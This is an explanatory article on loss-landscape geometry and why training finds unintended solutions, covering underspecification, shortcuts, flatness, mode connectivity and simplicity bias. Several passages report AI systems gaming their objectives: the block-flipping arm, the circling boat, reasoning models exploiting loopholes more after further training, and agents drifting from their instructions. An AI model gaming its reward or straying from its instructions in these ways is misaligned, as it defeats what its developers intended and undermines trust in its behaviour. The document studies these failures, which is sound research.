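# Loss-landscape geometry and the risk that optimisation finds unintended solutions

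## What counts as an unintended solution?

A neural network is a mathematical function with many adjustable numbers, called parameters. A small image classifier has millions of them, and the language models behind chatbots have billions or more. Developers choose a loss, a number that measures how badly the network does on a set of examples (the training data). A computer adjusts the parameters until the loss is low, so the developers do not write the rule that the network follows.

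Gradient descent is the usual way to adjust the parameters. At each step, the computer works out how the loss would change if each parameter moved slightly, then shifts them all a little in the direction that lowers the loss. The step is w ← w − η∇L(w), where w is the list of parameters, L(w) is the loss, ∇L(w) points in the direction in which the loss rises fastest, and η is a small step size. Researchers picture the loss as a height over the space of all parameter settings, called the loss landscape, and gradient descent moves downhill in it.

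*Math for AI Safety* (Levine, 2026), a survey for mathematicians, notes that astronomically many parameter settings of a large network fit the training examples perfectly but give wildly different outputs on other inputs. The solution set consists of the settings whose training loss falls below some small threshold. An unintended solution is a member of that set that follows a rule the network's designers did not want and that departs from the wanted rule on inputs outside the training examples. The definition requires this departure because many differences between parameter settings are harmless. For instance, swapping two neurons along with their connections does not change what the network computes.

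The standard check for bad solutions is a held-out test, in which developers set aside some examples, train the network on the rest, and score it on the ones it hasn't seen. This catches a network that has only memorised its training data. But the held-out examples come from the same source as the training examples, so a good score is only evidence about how the network handles more inputs from that source. When the inputs in use come from a different source, researchers call the change distribution shift and the inputs out of distribution.

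### Equal scores, different behaviour

D'Amour, Heller and colleagues (2020), in *Underspecification Presents Challenges for Credibility in Modern Machine Learning*, call a training procedure underspecified if it could return many different predictors that score about equally well on held-out data. Their simplest example is a textbook model of an epidemic with two unknowns, the transmission rate β and the number of days D for which an infected person stays infectious. Early on, when almost everyone is still susceptible, infections grow exponentially at the rate β − 1/D, so early case counts determine only that difference.

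Suppose cases grow at 0.2 per day. A transmission rate β of 0.3 per day with an infectious period D of 10 days fits the data, and so does β = 0.6 with D = 2.5. With the first pair, each early case infects three others and about 30% of the population is infected at the peak. With the second, each early case infects 1.5 others and the peak is about 6%. D'Amour and colleagues show pairs whose predicted peaks differ by orders of magnitude. Which pair their fitting procedure returned depended on the arbitrary value of D at which the search started.

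The same thing happens in networks of practical size. The team trained 50 copies of ResNet-50, a standard image classifier, changing only the random seed, the number from which a computer derives its random choices during training. On the standard test the copies performed almost identically, averaging 75.9% accuracy with a standard deviation of about 0.1 percentage points. On heavily pixelated versions of the same images, the average fell to 19.7% and the standard deviation rose to 2.4 points. Accuracy on the standard test did not reliably predict which copies would handle corrupted images well. When the researchers changed the brightness instead, the standard deviation was only 0.3 points, so how much the solutions differ depends on how the images are altered.

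*Fairness Beyond a Single Run* (2026) gives a starker example from speech recognition. Six training runs with different seeds have word error rates within 0.04 points of each other on held-out recordings from the training source, but their error rates span 8.57 points on a different collection of recordings. The run with the lowest error rate on the held-out recordings has the highest on the other collection.

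A difference in accuracy does not by itself show that two networks follow different rules. D'Amour and colleagues come closer to showing this with BERT, an early language model that they adapted to judge how similar two sentences are. Across 100 versions, agreement with human judgements stayed between 0.87 and 0.90. They also measured how strongly each version associated professions with men or women, and compared this with US employment figures. The correlation ranged from 0.3 to 0.7. Some versions relied heavily on gender as a shortcut, meaning a cue that predicts the answer in training but not in general, while others with almost the same score relied on it much less.

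In an underspecified problem, the intended rule scores as well as the alternatives, and training may or may not find it. Other shortcuts arise without underspecification because they score better than the intended rule. One skin-cancer classifier relied on the ink marks that doctors had drawn around suspicious lesions. Those marks carried real information about the diagnosis, so a network that ignored them would have scored worse, and one would expect every retrained copy to have the same defect.

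Retraining with new seeds is a useful but weak test for this. Fifty seeds sample a tiny part of the solution set, and all of them share the biases of the network and the training method. If fifty copies behave alike, the training procedure is consistent, but all fifty may have learned the same unintended solution.

### A coin at the end of the level

The most familiar example of consistent error comes from reinforcement learning, in which developers score a system's actions with a numerical reward and adjust its parameters to earn more of it. In *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, Langosco, Koch and colleagues (2021) trained agents on CoinRun, a video game, with the coin always at the far end of the level. When the coin lay elsewhere, the agents generally ran past it. Levine reduces the game to one dimension, which makes it small enough to work through by hand.

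Suppose a level is a row of ten squares. The agent can step left or right and is rewarded for reaching the coin, which is always on square 10 in training. A policy is a rule that turns what an agent observes into what it does, and here the policies "move right" and "go to the coin" both earn the full reward. They choose the same step from each of squares 1 to 9, so no held-out level with the coin on square 10 can distinguish between them. If the coin is on square 3 and the agent is on square 7, "move right" takes the agent away from the coin, while "go to the coin" takes it left.

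We can see the full solution set if the agent has just two parameters, a and b. The agent computes a + b·d, where d is the coin's position minus its own, and steps right if the result is positive and left if it is negative. Setting a = 1, b = 0 yields "move right", and a = 0, b = 1 yields "go to the coin". During training d runs from 1 to 9, so a setting fits whenever a + b and a + 9b are both positive. Doubling both parameters changes no decision, so we can represent the possible agents as directions around a circle. The directions that fit the training data fill an arc of about 141 degrees. Agents in 64% of that arc go to the coin wherever it lies, and those in 9% always move right. Agents in the remaining 27% turn back for the coin only if it is far enough behind them.

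Most solutions here are the intended one, but that depends on the units in which the agent receives the distance. If we measure the distance in level-lengths, dividing d by ten, the agent can still express exactly the same behaviours, and the training levels do not change. But solutions that go to the coin now make up only 8% of the fitting arc, while those that always move right make up 67% and mixed ones 25%.

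Changing the units also changes the solution that gradient descent finds. Suppose this agent is trained to imitate correct play with the logistic loss, a standard loss for yes-or-no decisions. In the original units, training moves the parameters towards the direction a = b, for which the agent goes to the coin (with a tie when the coin is on the square immediately to the left). With distance measured in level-lengths, training moves them towards a = 10b, for which the agent walks right wherever the coin is. The starting values of a and b make no difference in the long run. Levine states more generally that the outcome for linear policies depends on how the inputs are encoded, not on the initial parameters. For networks with a hidden layer, Levine lists the question as open, even when the layer has only two neurons.

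### Wrong objective, wrong rule, changed rule

An agent that runs past a coin could have gone wrong for several reasons, and they call for different remedies.

An unintended solution may arise because the developers rewarded the wrong thing. Krakovna, Uesato and colleagues (2020), in *Specification gaming*, use that term for behaviour that satisfies the literal objective without achieving the intended outcome. In one of their examples, researchers wanted a robot arm to stack a red Lego block on a blue one, and rewarded it for the height of the red block's bottom face. The arm flipped the red block over instead. In another, a boat in a racing game earned extra reward for hitting green blocks along the course, and it went in circles hitting the same ones instead of finishing the race. *AI Finds A Way* (2026) adds cases where the reward is reasonable but a bug in the environment lets the agent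 bypass the task, and treats the line between these and faulty rewards as fuzzy. In the ten-square level, specification gaming would mean rewarding the agent for each step to the right when the developers wanted it to get the coin. Only a better objective would help, because gradient descent would already have optimised the one it was given.

The coin example as it stands is different, because the reward there is correct. Langosco and colleagues call this goal misgeneralisation, in which the agent keeps its skills out of distribution but earns little reward because it acts as if it were optimising some other reward function. They distinguish this from a failure of capability, in which the agent gets stuck or flails about. To make "as if" precise, they compare how probable the agent's movements are if it is pursuing some reward with how probable they are if it is running a fixed routine with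 no aim. Goal misgeneralisation requires that the agent earn low reward on the new inputs and that its movements be, on average, more probable under the first explanation.

*Goal Misgeneralization* (Shah, Varma and colleagues, 2022) extends the idea beyond reinforcement learning and adds the condition that the system must be capable of the intended task in the new setting, meaning that a little further tuning would be enough for it to do the task well. Neither definition requires the network to have anything like a desire. A "goal" here is a description of behaviour, and several goals may describe the same behaviour equally well, as they do in training.

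In practice, a bad objective differs from a misgeneralised one in when a person could notice the problem. Anyone watching a boat go in circles during training can see that something is wrong, but an agent moving towards a coin on square 10 looks fine whichever rule it follows.

Real cases can be hard to classify. Shah and colleagues discuss InstructGPT, a language model that OpenAI trained on human ratings to be helpful, truthful and harmless, but which gave detailed advice on shoplifting. Perhaps it had seen few harmful questions in training and had learned to be informative whatever the question. But the raters had been told to put helpfulness first, so they might have approved of the shoplifting answer, in which case the feedback was at fault. Shah and colleagues leave the question open. *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks* (2025) points out that both faults can also occur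 in one system, when developers specify a goal imperfectly and the system then generalises badly from it.

Finally, a network may follow the wanted rule and then lose it in later training. Developers rarely stop after one round, and each further round changes the parameters. Goal drift here means a change in what a trained system pursues, caused by further training. *Towards Understanding Specification Gaming in Reasoning Models* (Nishimura-Gasparian, McCarthy and Lindner, 2026) offers some evidence of how large such changes can be. It compares four pairs of language models, where the second model in each pair came from the first through additional reinforcement learning, largely on maths and coding problems. In every pair, the second model exploited loopholes more often in tasks such as recording sales against a quota, with relative increases of between 32% and 170%. The average increase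 was 301% on coding tasks and 43% on tasks that involved no coding.

Some of that increase is probably due to skill, since a few of the earlier models could not get far enough in the harder tasks to cheat at them. The experiment therefore shows that later training changed behaviour outside the subjects it covered, but is weaker evidence that the training changed a goal.

Much recent work uses "goal drift" in a different sense, to mean that a model strays from its instructions during a conversation. Menon, Saebo and colleagues (2026), in *Inherited Goal Drift*, told language models to maximise profit from a simulated stock portfolio, while messages in the simulation pressed them to cut emissions instead. Most newer models followed their instructions for 30 steps. But when they took over for 10 further steps from a weaker model that had strayed during its own 30 steps, several continued in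 its direction. *Technical Report* (2025), which introduced the trading simulation, attributes such drift more to models continuing the pattern of the preceding text than to the text's length. *Drift No More?* (2025) proposes that drift in long conversations levels off. The parameters stay fixed in all these experiments, so each new conversation starts with the same network, at the same point in the loss landscape.

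### What selects the solution?

Defining goal misgeneralisation is not enough to predict when it will happen. Langosco and colleagues give two preconditions: training varied enough to teach robust skills, and a proxy that correlates with the intended objective in training but diverges from it later. They note that almost every real problem meets both. The outcome then depends on inductive bias, which is whatever makes a learning method favour some solutions over others that fit the data equally well.

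Pepin Lehalleur, Hoogland and colleagues (2025), in *You Are What You Eat*, observe that most current methods for making AI systems behave as intended work by shaping the training data, so they affect the rule inside the network only indirectly. If several rules fit the data, something other than the data must determine which one the network learns.

The geometry of the loss landscape may help explain why training finds one solution rather than another that also fits. Training may tend to find the rules that occupy more of the low-loss region, or the path gradient descent takes may matter more than how much of that region each rule occupies. In the ten-square level the two roughly agreed, since in both units gradient descent headed for the kind of agent that filled most of the fitting arc. But that example has only two parameters, and changing the units reversed which kind of agent that was.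 For networks with billions of parameters, what decides which fitting solution training finds, and whether the landscape's geometry predicts it, are still wide-open questions that matter for safety.

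## How is the shape of a loss landscape described?

Researchers describe the loss landscape with words borrowed from geography, such as valley, basin and barrier. Some have exact definitions, but others change meaning from paper to paper. A network with two parameters is enough to define most of them and to show where they cause confusion.

Suppose a network has one input x, one hidden neuron and one output. The weight w1 multiplies the input, the weight w2 multiplies the result, and the output is w1·w2·x. We train the network on a single example with input 1 and correct output 1. The loss is half the squared error, L = ½(w1·w2 − 1)².

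The loss is zero whenever w1·w2 = 1, for example at (1, 1), (10, 0.1) and (−2, −0.5). These points form a curve with two branches, one where both weights are positive and one where both are negative. Every point on the curve gives the same function, which returns its input unchanged. If we accept any loss up to 0.005, the solution set widens into two strips where w1·w2 lies between 0.9 and 1.1.

### Slope and curvature

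The gradient here, written ∇L in the gradient-descent step, is (w1·w2 − 1)·(w2, w1). It is zero on the curve and at the origin. Gradient descent stops wherever the gradient is zero, so we need the curvature to know what kind of point it has reached.

The Hessian is the table of second derivatives of the loss. Its eigenvalues are the curvatures along a set of perpendicular directions, positive for those along which the loss curves upwards and negative for those along which it curves downwards. The gradient is zero at both minima and saddles. At a minimum, no nearby point has a lower loss, so no eigenvalue is negative. At a saddle, the loss rises in some directions and falls in others. In our example, the origin is a saddle with a loss of ½ and eigenvalues of 1 and −1. From there, the loss falls if the two weights grow with the same sign and rises if their signs differ.

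On the curve of minima, the eigenvalues are 0 and w1² + w2². The zero eigenvalue corresponds to the direction along the curve, where the loss does not change. Researchers call the presence of such directions degeneracy. A zero eigenvalue suggests a flat direction but does not prove one. For example, the loss w⁴ has zero curvature at its minimum but rises on both sides. The local learning coefficient, discussed later with singular learning theory, captures such differences.

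Zhao (2025), in *Symmetry in Neural Network Parameter Spaces*, attributes much of the degeneracy in neural networks to symmetries, which are changes to the parameters that leave the network's function unchanged. *Parameter Symmetries Determine Representational Geometry in Overparameterized Nonlinear Networks* (2026) lists three familiar symmetries: permuting neurons, scaling weights by a positive factor, and flipping signs. Our network has the last two. Multiplying w1 by 10 and dividing w2 by 10 moves us along a branch, and flipping both signs takes us to the other branch.

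Degeneracy from symmetry is harmless, but degeneracy can also come from gaps in the data. Suppose a different network computes w1·x1 + w2·x2, and both inputs and the correct output equal 1 in every training example. The loss is ½(w1 + w2 − 1)², and its minima form a straight line. The network uses only the first input at (1, 0) and only the second at (0, 1). If the second input is a shortcut, (1, 0) is the intended rule and (0, 1) is an unintended solution. Yet every entry of the Hessian is 1, just as it is for the first network at (1, 1). So we cannot tell from the curvature of the training loss whether moving along a flat direction changes what the network does on new inputs.

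### One function, many sharpnesses

Sharpness is how fast the loss rises around a solution, and the usual measure is the largest eigenvalue of the Hessian. For the first network, this eigenvalue is w1² + w2², which equals 2 at (1, 1) and 100.01 at (10, 0.1). The network computes the same function at both points, but a step of length 0.1 in the steepest direction raises the loss by about 0.01 from the first point and about 0.5 from the second.

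Many researchers have hoped that flat solutions generalise better than sharp ones. They reason that a solution which tolerates small errors in its parameters can be written down less precisely, and so is simpler and less likely to have overfitted. Dinh, Pascanu and colleagues (2017) raised the now-standard objection in *Sharp Minima Can Generalize For Deep Nets*. Most image classifiers use rectifiers, neurons that output max(0, z) for an input z. If we multiply the weights coming into a rectifier by a positive number α and divide those going out by α, the network's output doesn't change. Using this rescaling, they proved that any minimum with a non-zero Hessian has an equivalent whose Hessian has a largest eigenvalue as big as we like. So whenever one solution generalises better than another, the better one has an equivalent that is sharper than the worse one.

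Other definitions of sharpness have the same problem. One is the largest rise in loss within a fixed distance of the solution. Rescaling can shrink the first layer's weights until a point where they are all zero, and the network ignores its input, lies within that distance. Another definition is the sum of the Hessian's eigenvalues, which rescaling can also increase without limit. Dinh and colleagues showed that in deep networks rescaling can make many eigenvalues large at once, so averaging over directions does not solve the problem. With the network's usual parameters, the only measure for which they found no such counterexample was the largest rise in loss within a randomly chosen subspace.

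The objection applies beyond rectifier networks, because we can always change the parameters' coordinates. If a single parameter w has the loss ½(w − 1)², the curvature is 1. If we store v = w/10 instead, the loss becomes ½(10v − 1)² and the curvature becomes 100, though the model can still represent the same functions. Raw sharpness therefore depends on the parameterisation as well as the function.

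The objection defeats the claim that a solution generalises well because its raw Hessian is small, but not the weaker claim that, among the solutions a given training method reaches with a given parameterisation, the flatter ones tend to generalise better. Dinh and colleagues accept that experiments had found such a pattern. Gradient descent also moves through the raw parameters, so raw sharpness can affect where it settles, which matters for the later discussion of the stability of large steps.

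Still, the problem arises in ordinary training. Li, Xu and colleagues (2017), in *Visualizing the Loss Landscape of Neural Nets*, trained an image classifier with small batches of 128 images per step and large batches of 8,192, and plotted the loss along the straight line through the two solutions. The small-batch solution looked wide and the large-batch one sharp. When they added weight decay, a penalty that shrinks the weights, the large-batch solution looked flatter than the small-batch one. But small batches generalised better in every case. The plots mostly reflected the size of the weights, which did not affect these networks' predictions because a later operation rescaled each layer's output.

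We can repair this by measuring each change relative to the size of the weight. If we perturb w1 and w2 by fractions of their own values, the sharpness of our network is 2 everywhere on the curve. Li and colleagues do something similar with groups of weights, and in their rescaled plots the large-batch solutions are slightly sharper and have higher test error, as the flatness hypothesis predicts. Miyagawa (2026), in *Symmetry-quotient Flatness and Generalization*, treats all parameter settings related by a symmetry as a single point before measuring curvature. In our example, each branch collapses to the product p = w1·w2, and the loss becomes ½(p − 1)². The curvature still depends on how we choose to measure distance between the collapsed points.

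A measure that is unaffected by rescaling may still predict nothing. *How Far Can Sharpness and Complexity Jointly Explain Generalization?* (2026) notes that rescaling is only one of many ways to change the parameters without changing the function. *Rényi Sharpness* (2025) proposes a measure that is unchanged by rescaling but not by non-linear changes of coordinates, and treats invariance as necessary but not sufficient for a good measure. In the synthetic tasks of *A Function-Centric Perspective on Flat and Sharp Minima* (2025), both sharp and flat models generalised perfectly. Most of this literature uses "generalise" to mean doing well on new examples from the same source as the training data, which an unintended solution may also do.

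### Barriers and paths

Sharpness describes the surroundings of one solution. To compare two solutions A and B, researchers often walk along the straight line between them, setting the parameters to (1 − t)A + tB as t goes from 0 to 1, and record the loss. The loss barrier is the largest value of

L((1 − t)A + tB) − [(1 − t)L(A) + tL(B)].

The term in brackets is what the loss would be if it changed steadily from one end to the other. *Linear Mode Connectivity and the Lottery Ticket Hypothesis* (Frankle, Dziugaite and colleagues, 2019) subtracts the average of the two ends instead. If the loss climbs steadily from 0.1 to 0.5, the formula above gives no barrier and this version gives 0.2. *BUMP* (Kiss, Muntag and colleagues, 2026) also subtracts the average, and for this reason restricts the definition to models with roughly equal losses. The barrier also depends on whether we measure the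 loss on training or held-out data.

Two trained solutions are mode connected if some path between them keeps the loss low, and linearly mode connected if the straight path does. In our example, the minima (10, 0.1) and (0.1, 10) are mode connected because the loss is zero all along the curve joining them. But the straight line between them passes through (5.05, 5.05), where the loss is about 300. Such a rise in loss along the straight line is called a barrier. *Understanding Mode Connectivity via Parameter Space Symmetry* (2025) proves that, for a class of multi-layer linear networks, the barrier between solutions related by a symmetry can be unbounded. The second network has a straight line of minima, so there is no barrier between the intended rule at (1, 0) and the shortcut at (0, 1). A barrier is therefore neither necessary nor sufficient for two networks to follow different rules, although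 barriers and different rules may well go together in practice.

No low-loss path connects the two branches of our curve, because going from positive weights to negative ones takes at least one weight through zero, where the loss is ½. Adding a second hidden neuron with weights v1 and v2, so that the loss is ½(w1·w2 + v1·v2 − 1)², creates a zero-loss path. Along this path, the first neuron's weights shrink to zero as the second's grow, then become increasingly negative as the second's shrink back to zero. Setting w1 = w2 = cos θ and v1 = v2 = sin θ traces the path as θ goes from 0 to π. This is one reason to expect large networks, which have spare neurons, to have better-connected solutions than small ones.

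For large networks, researchers search numerically for low-loss paths between trained networks. Yao, Zhang and Tian (2026), in *Mode Connectivity Beyond Classifiers*, repeatedly moved one trained network's weights a little way towards another's and retrained briefly to bring the loss back down. This produced low-loss paths for an image generator and for a model that matches pictures with text, although the weights of some layers came close to the second network's without matching them exactly. Failing to find a path through such a search is only weak evidence that none exists.

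Some loss barriers on the straight line between two networks' weights disappear when researchers first reorder one network's neurons to match the other's. But Kiss and colleagues found that barriers between narrow versions of one image classifier stayed large even after matching. *Do We Really Need Permutations?* (2025) reports that averaging the weights of sufficiently wide models works without matching.

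Barriers can also help to measure path dependence, which is how much the final solution depends on the starting parameters, the order of the data and earlier stages of training. Frankle and colleagues trained a network for k steps, made two copies, and finished training them with different data orders and different random alterations of the images. They then measured the error at 30 points along the straight line between the copies, and counted the network as stable at step k if the barrier was below 2 percentage points. When they split the copies at the start of training, the error between most pairs rose to the level of random guessing, but a small network for reading handwritten digits was an exception. ResNet-20, a small image classifier, became stable after 3% of its training, and the larger ResNet-50 after 20%.

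For two of the networks, the researchers gave every pair a full-length run after the split, to check whether the results arose only because copies split later had less time to drift apart. The results hardly changed. Something in the first part of training had determined which linearly connected region the network would end up in. However, the experiment measures path dependence in the parameters, which need not mean path dependence in behaviour. With very small steps, our two-weight network ends near (3.02, 0.33) if it starts at (3, 0) and near (1.27, 0.79) if it starts at (1, 0), but it learns the same function both times.

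### Three meanings of "basin"

A basin is ordinarily a hollow that collects whatever falls into it, but papers on neural networks use the word for at least three different things. Our example shows how they differ.

A basin of attraction is the set of starting points from which training reaches a given solution. If the steps are very small, gradient descent on our loss keeps w1² − w2² constant. The basin of (1, 1) is therefore the half-line where w1 = w2 and both are positive, which has no area. The basin of the whole positive branch is the half of the plane where w1 + w2 > 0.

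Basin volume is the amount of low-loss parameter space around a solution. The low-loss strip is about 0.14 thick at (1, 1) and 0.02 thick at (10, 0.1), so the first solution has about seven times as much room nearby. But the whole strip has infinite area, because it covers about 0.46 between w1 = 1 and w1 = 10, and each further tenfold increase in w1 adds the same area. Dinh and colleagues prove that in rectifier networks with one hidden layer, every minimum lies in a connected low-loss region of infinite volume, except minima where a whole layer is zero. Comparing volumes therefore requires choosing a bounded region or weighting some parameter settings more than others, and the result can depend on the region or weighting chosen.

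A linearly connected basin is a set of solutions joined by straight low-loss lines. *Linear Connectivity Reveals Generalization Strategies* (Juneja, Bansal and colleagues, 2022) requires that the loss at any weighted average of points in the basin exceed the same weighted average of their losses by no more than a tolerance ε. If ε is zero, (1, 1) shares a basin with no other minimum, because every straight line between two minima on its branch leaves the curve. If ε is 0.005, (1, 1) connects to minima as far out as (1.86, 0.54) on one side and (0.54, 1.86) on the other, but those two don't connect to each other, so linear connection doesn't automatically sort solutions into separate basins. To group trained models into basins, Juneja and colleagues use a related distance called the convexity gap.

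Pairwise connections don't guarantee a shared basin in larger networks either. Three models can have low loss along every edge of the triangle between them and high loss in the middle. Sharma, Kwok and colleagues (2024), in *Simultaneous linear connectivity of neural networks modulo permutation*, argue that earlier evidence supported only the weak claim that, for each pair of networks, some reordering of neurons removes the barrier between them. They found early signs that a stronger claim may hold as networks get wider, namely that one reordering of each network connects it to all the others at once.

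An argument can go wrong if it switches between senses of "basin". For example, one might argue that training is more likely to find shortcuts because they have bigger basins. If "bigger" refers to volume, the argument must also assume that training lands in regions in proportion to their volume. In our example, that assumption fails if every run starts near (10, 0), because every run then ends near (10, 0.1) even though the region around (1, 1) has the largest volume.

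Two models in the same linearly connected basin can follow different rules, as on the straight line from (1, 0) to (0, 1) in the second network. A wide basin also doesn't guarantee that a well-behaved model will keep its behaviour through further training. Further training usually uses new data, which changes the loss and therefore the landscape, so the bottom of the old basin may be a steep slope in the new one.

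These inferences may still hold for particular networks, but they need to be checked. Juneja and colleagues tested one by following training runs to see whether models in a linearly connected group stay in it as training continues. Training can also affect which geometry researchers observe. *Understanding Mode Connectivity via Parameter Space Symmetry* proves that the barriers on straight paths between minima can be unbounded. It suggests that researchers still often find linear connections because gradient descent reaches only a small part of the set of minima.

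### What a two-dimensional picture leaves out

Much of the intuition about loss landscapes comes from pictures of smooth bowls and jagged mountains. To make such a picture, researchers typically take a trained network, choose two random directions in parameter space, and plot the loss over the plane they span. For a network with a million parameters, the plot leaves out 999,998 dimensions.

A picture of the loss along one or two random directions can hide a saddle's downward directions. A random direction mixes a little of every direction, so the curvature along it is close to the average curvature. Suppose a saddle has 1,000 dimensions, 990 with curvature 1 and 10 with curvature −1. The curvature along a random direction will almost always be very close to 0.98, so nearly every picture would show a bowl, even though there are ten independent ways down. In *Visualizing high-dimensional loss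 landscapes with Hessian directions*, Böttcher and Wheeler (2022) drew 10,000 random planes through a saddle with more upward than downward directions, and only about 0.5% of the planes showed a saddle.

They found the same with ResNet-56, an image classifier with 855,770 parameters. The trained network was at a saddle, since its Hessian had a smallest eigenvalue of −16.4 and a largest of 5,007.9. A plot of the loss in a random plane seemed to show a minimum, but a plot along the directions of those two eigenvalues showed the saddle. Li and colleagues had already warned that a convex-looking plot need not mean a convex landscape. They also computed eigenvalues, and were somewhat reassured that in the smooth-looking regions the negative ones were tiny compared with the positive ones. The same is true of ResNet-56, where the ratio is about 0.3%. So slight a downward curve barely affects the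 average shape of the landscape, but gradient descent could follow it to a different solution.

Plots on random planes also fail to show other solutions. Kiss and colleagues moved a trained classifier in a random direction, by the distance to another trained network, and its accuracy hardly changed. A plot along that direction would show a broad plateau whether or not a ridge separated the two networks. According to Yao and colleagues, early plots of this kind encouraged the belief that trained networks sit in isolated basins, but the discovery of curved low-loss paths has since undermined that belief.

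The path of training is just as hard to see. Two random directions in a million-dimensional space are almost exactly perpendicular, so a random plane captures almost none of the movement from the starting point to the solution. Li and colleagues got better pictures by choosing the two directions in which the parameters varied most during training, which captured between 40% and 90% of the variation in the path. Such a plot shows fairly well where one run went, but little about the other solutions that the run could have reached.

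## Do shortcuts occupy wider and flatter regions than the intended rule?

A shortcut could have a geometric advantage over the intended rule if more starting points lead to it, if it fills more of the low-loss region, or if the loss rises more slowly around it. To check this, researchers need a task in which both rules fit the training data equally well.

### Which cue do networks pick?

In *Which Shortcut Cues Will DNNs Choose?*, Scimeca, Oh and colleagues (2021) built such a task from DSprites, a collection of synthetic images that each show a simple shape on a black background. They coloured the shapes and chose training images in which several cues always vary together. For example, class 1 might contain only small red triangles, class 2 only medium green squares, and class 3 only large blue ellipses. A network can then classify every training image correctly from colour, shape or size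 alone.

Images with new combinations of cues show which cue a network uses. For a small blue square, an answer of 1 means that the network went by size, 2 by shape and 3 by colour. Scimeca and colleagues tested each network on all the combinations and scored its answers against each cue. A network that always goes by colour scores 100% on colour and 33%, which is chance, on every other cue. No network can score 100% on two cues, because the cues disagree on the new combinations. The solutions that score 100% on different cues therefore form separate parts of a single solution set.

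The team trained a fully connected network, a ResNet-20 and a vision transformer (a network that processes an image as a series of patches), each from ten random starting points. The cues were colour, shape, size and orientation. All three networks scored close to 100% on colour. The fully connected network and the transformer were at chance on the other three cues, while ResNet-20 also partly learned size, shape and orientation, in that order. When the researchers let colour vary at random, the networks relied on size instead.

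The pattern was weaker on UTKFace, a set of face photographs labelled by age, gender and ethnicity. Networks relied most on ethnicity, then gender, then age, but no single cue accounted for their perfect scores on held-out faces in which all three agreed. Scimeca and colleagues suspect that the networks used some further, unlabelled cue. A combination of the three labelled cues would also fit the results. With two classes, a network that took a majority vote of the cues would be right whenever they all agreed, but would match each single cue only 75% of the time across all combinations.

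Ordinary training hardly ever produced networks that used the other cues, so to compare the landscape around different solutions, the researchers trained ResNet-20 on all combinations of the cues, with labels that followed one cue. Each of these networks also fitted the original training images. When they plotted the original training loss on random planes, the surface looked wide and flat around the colour solution and like a narrow valley around the orientation solution. On faces the differences were smaller, and an estimate of the average curvature did not match the networks' preferences. The loss rose most steeply around the gender solution, although networks relied on gender more than on age.

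They also estimated the size of each solution's basin of attraction by moving the solution's parameters a random step, retraining the network on the original images for 50 passes through the data, and checking which cue it then used. Networks that had used colour returned to it even after large steps. Those that had used the other cues tended to switch to colour as the steps grew.

They also found curved low-loss paths between solutions that relied on different cues. Networks along a path usually switched cues quickly and only once. On the path from colour to orientation, the networks used colour most of the way.

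Scimeca and colleagues conclude that solutions for the favoured cues are far more abundant in parameter space, but their evidence is indirect. Retraining measures how strongly solutions attract the optimiser rather than how much volume they occupy, and a single curve gives little information about how much space lies on either side of it. How much of the curve lies in each region also depends on which curve the search finds.

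They attribute this to networks favouring cues with low Kolmogorov complexity, the length of the shortest program that produces a given result. Nobody can compute this length in general, so they shrank ResNet-20 and recorded the smallest version that could learn each cue with less than 1% training error.

| Cue | Parameters needed to learn it | Rank by use in ResNet-20 | Rank by basin of attraction |
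|---|---|---|---|
| Colour | 1,200 | 1 | 1 |
| Size | 4,600 | 2 | 3 |
| Shape | 17,600 | 3 | 2 |
| Orientation | more than 273,000 | 4 | 4 |

Complexity predicts the order in which ResNet-20 used the cues, but ranking the cues by their basins puts shape ahead of size. This comparison covers only four cues, though they differ greatly in complexity.

The wide, flat solution in this experiment sorts objects by colour, which is a shortcut only if the developers intended a different rule. The result therefore supports the narrower claim that simple rules have the advantage, which helps shortcuts when they are simpler than the intended rule.

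Learning speed could also explain the result. *Feature selection of neural networks is skewed towards the less abstract cue* (Wolnitza and Dellen, 2019) describes an earlier experiment with small black-and-white images in which both the distribution of scattered pixels and the combination of plus signs and crosses identified the class. A network trained on both cues scored 96% on images with only the scatter and 33%, or chance, on images with only the symbols. The same network could learn the symbols, scoring 100% when trained on them alone, but that took 849 passes through the data on average, against 95 for the scatter. Wolnitza and Dellen suggest that training settles in whichever minimum it can reach sooner.

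In another test, when 23% of the training images had a misleading scatter, networks learned both cues, scoring 85% on symbols alone and 77% on the scatter alone. So a modest share of counterexamples was enough to change the outcome, whatever geometric advantage the easier cue had.

Adnan, Ioannou and colleagues (2022), in *Monitoring Shortcut Learning using Mutual Information*, tested a more obvious shortcut. They trained networks to sort handwritten digits into odd and even, with a white patch in the corner of every even digit. Along the line from the starting parameters to the trained ones, the loss near the end was "surprisingly flat", whereas without the patch it formed a valley. However, adding the patch changes the training data and therefore the landscape, so the plot compares two different landscapes, each along one line. It doesn't show that the shortcut is flatter than the intended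 rule within the same landscape.

### Do random parameters compute simple functions?

The appeal to complexity assumes more generally that a network with randomly chosen parameters will probably compute something simple. Valle Pérez, Camargo and Louis (2018), in *Deep learning generalizes because the parameter-function map is biased towards simple functions*, tested this without any training. Their network had seven yes-or-no inputs, two hidden layers of 40 neurons each and one yes-or-no output. The inputs have 128 possible combinations, so there are 2^128 (about 3 × 10^38) possible functions, and the network can express almost all of them.

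Some of these functions came up repeatedly in ten billion samples of random parameters. If every function had been equally likely, the samples would almost certainly have contained no repeats. The probability of the r-th most common function was close to 1/(89r), so the most common one had a probability of about 1%. The frequent functions were all simple, meaning that a compression algorithm could greatly shorten the list of each function's 128 outputs.

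The theory behind this is an upper bound,

P(f) ≤ 2^(−aK(f) + b),

where P(f) is the probability that random parameters compute the function f, K(f) is an estimate of the function's complexity in bits, and a and b are constants that don't depend on f. If a = 1, every ten extra bits of complexity lower the ceiling about a thousandfold. The bound doesn't prove that a network has a simplicity bias. It only describes what the bias looks like if there is one, which is why the sampling experiment matters.

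A bias towards simple functions helps when the true rule is simple. When Valle Pérez and colleagues trained their small network on more complex target functions, it made more errors on new inputs. They also turned the bias into a guarantee. Suppose a network fits m training examples without error, and P(U) is the probability that random parameters would fit them all. If training samples from the solution set in proportion to volume, then with probability at least 1 − δ the expected error ε on new examples satisfies

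−ln(1 − ε) ≤ [ln(1/P(U)) + ln(2m/δ)] / (m − 1).

With 1,000 examples and δ = 0.05, random parameters that do no better than coin flips give P(U) = 2^−1000. The bound then allows an error of about 51%, which is useless for a yes-or-no question. If the network's bias suits the task and P(U) is 2^−100, the bound falls to about 8%.

This guarantee covers new examples from the same source as the training data. A colour network and a shape network can both satisfy it on images where colour and shape agree, so it does not rule out a shortcut.

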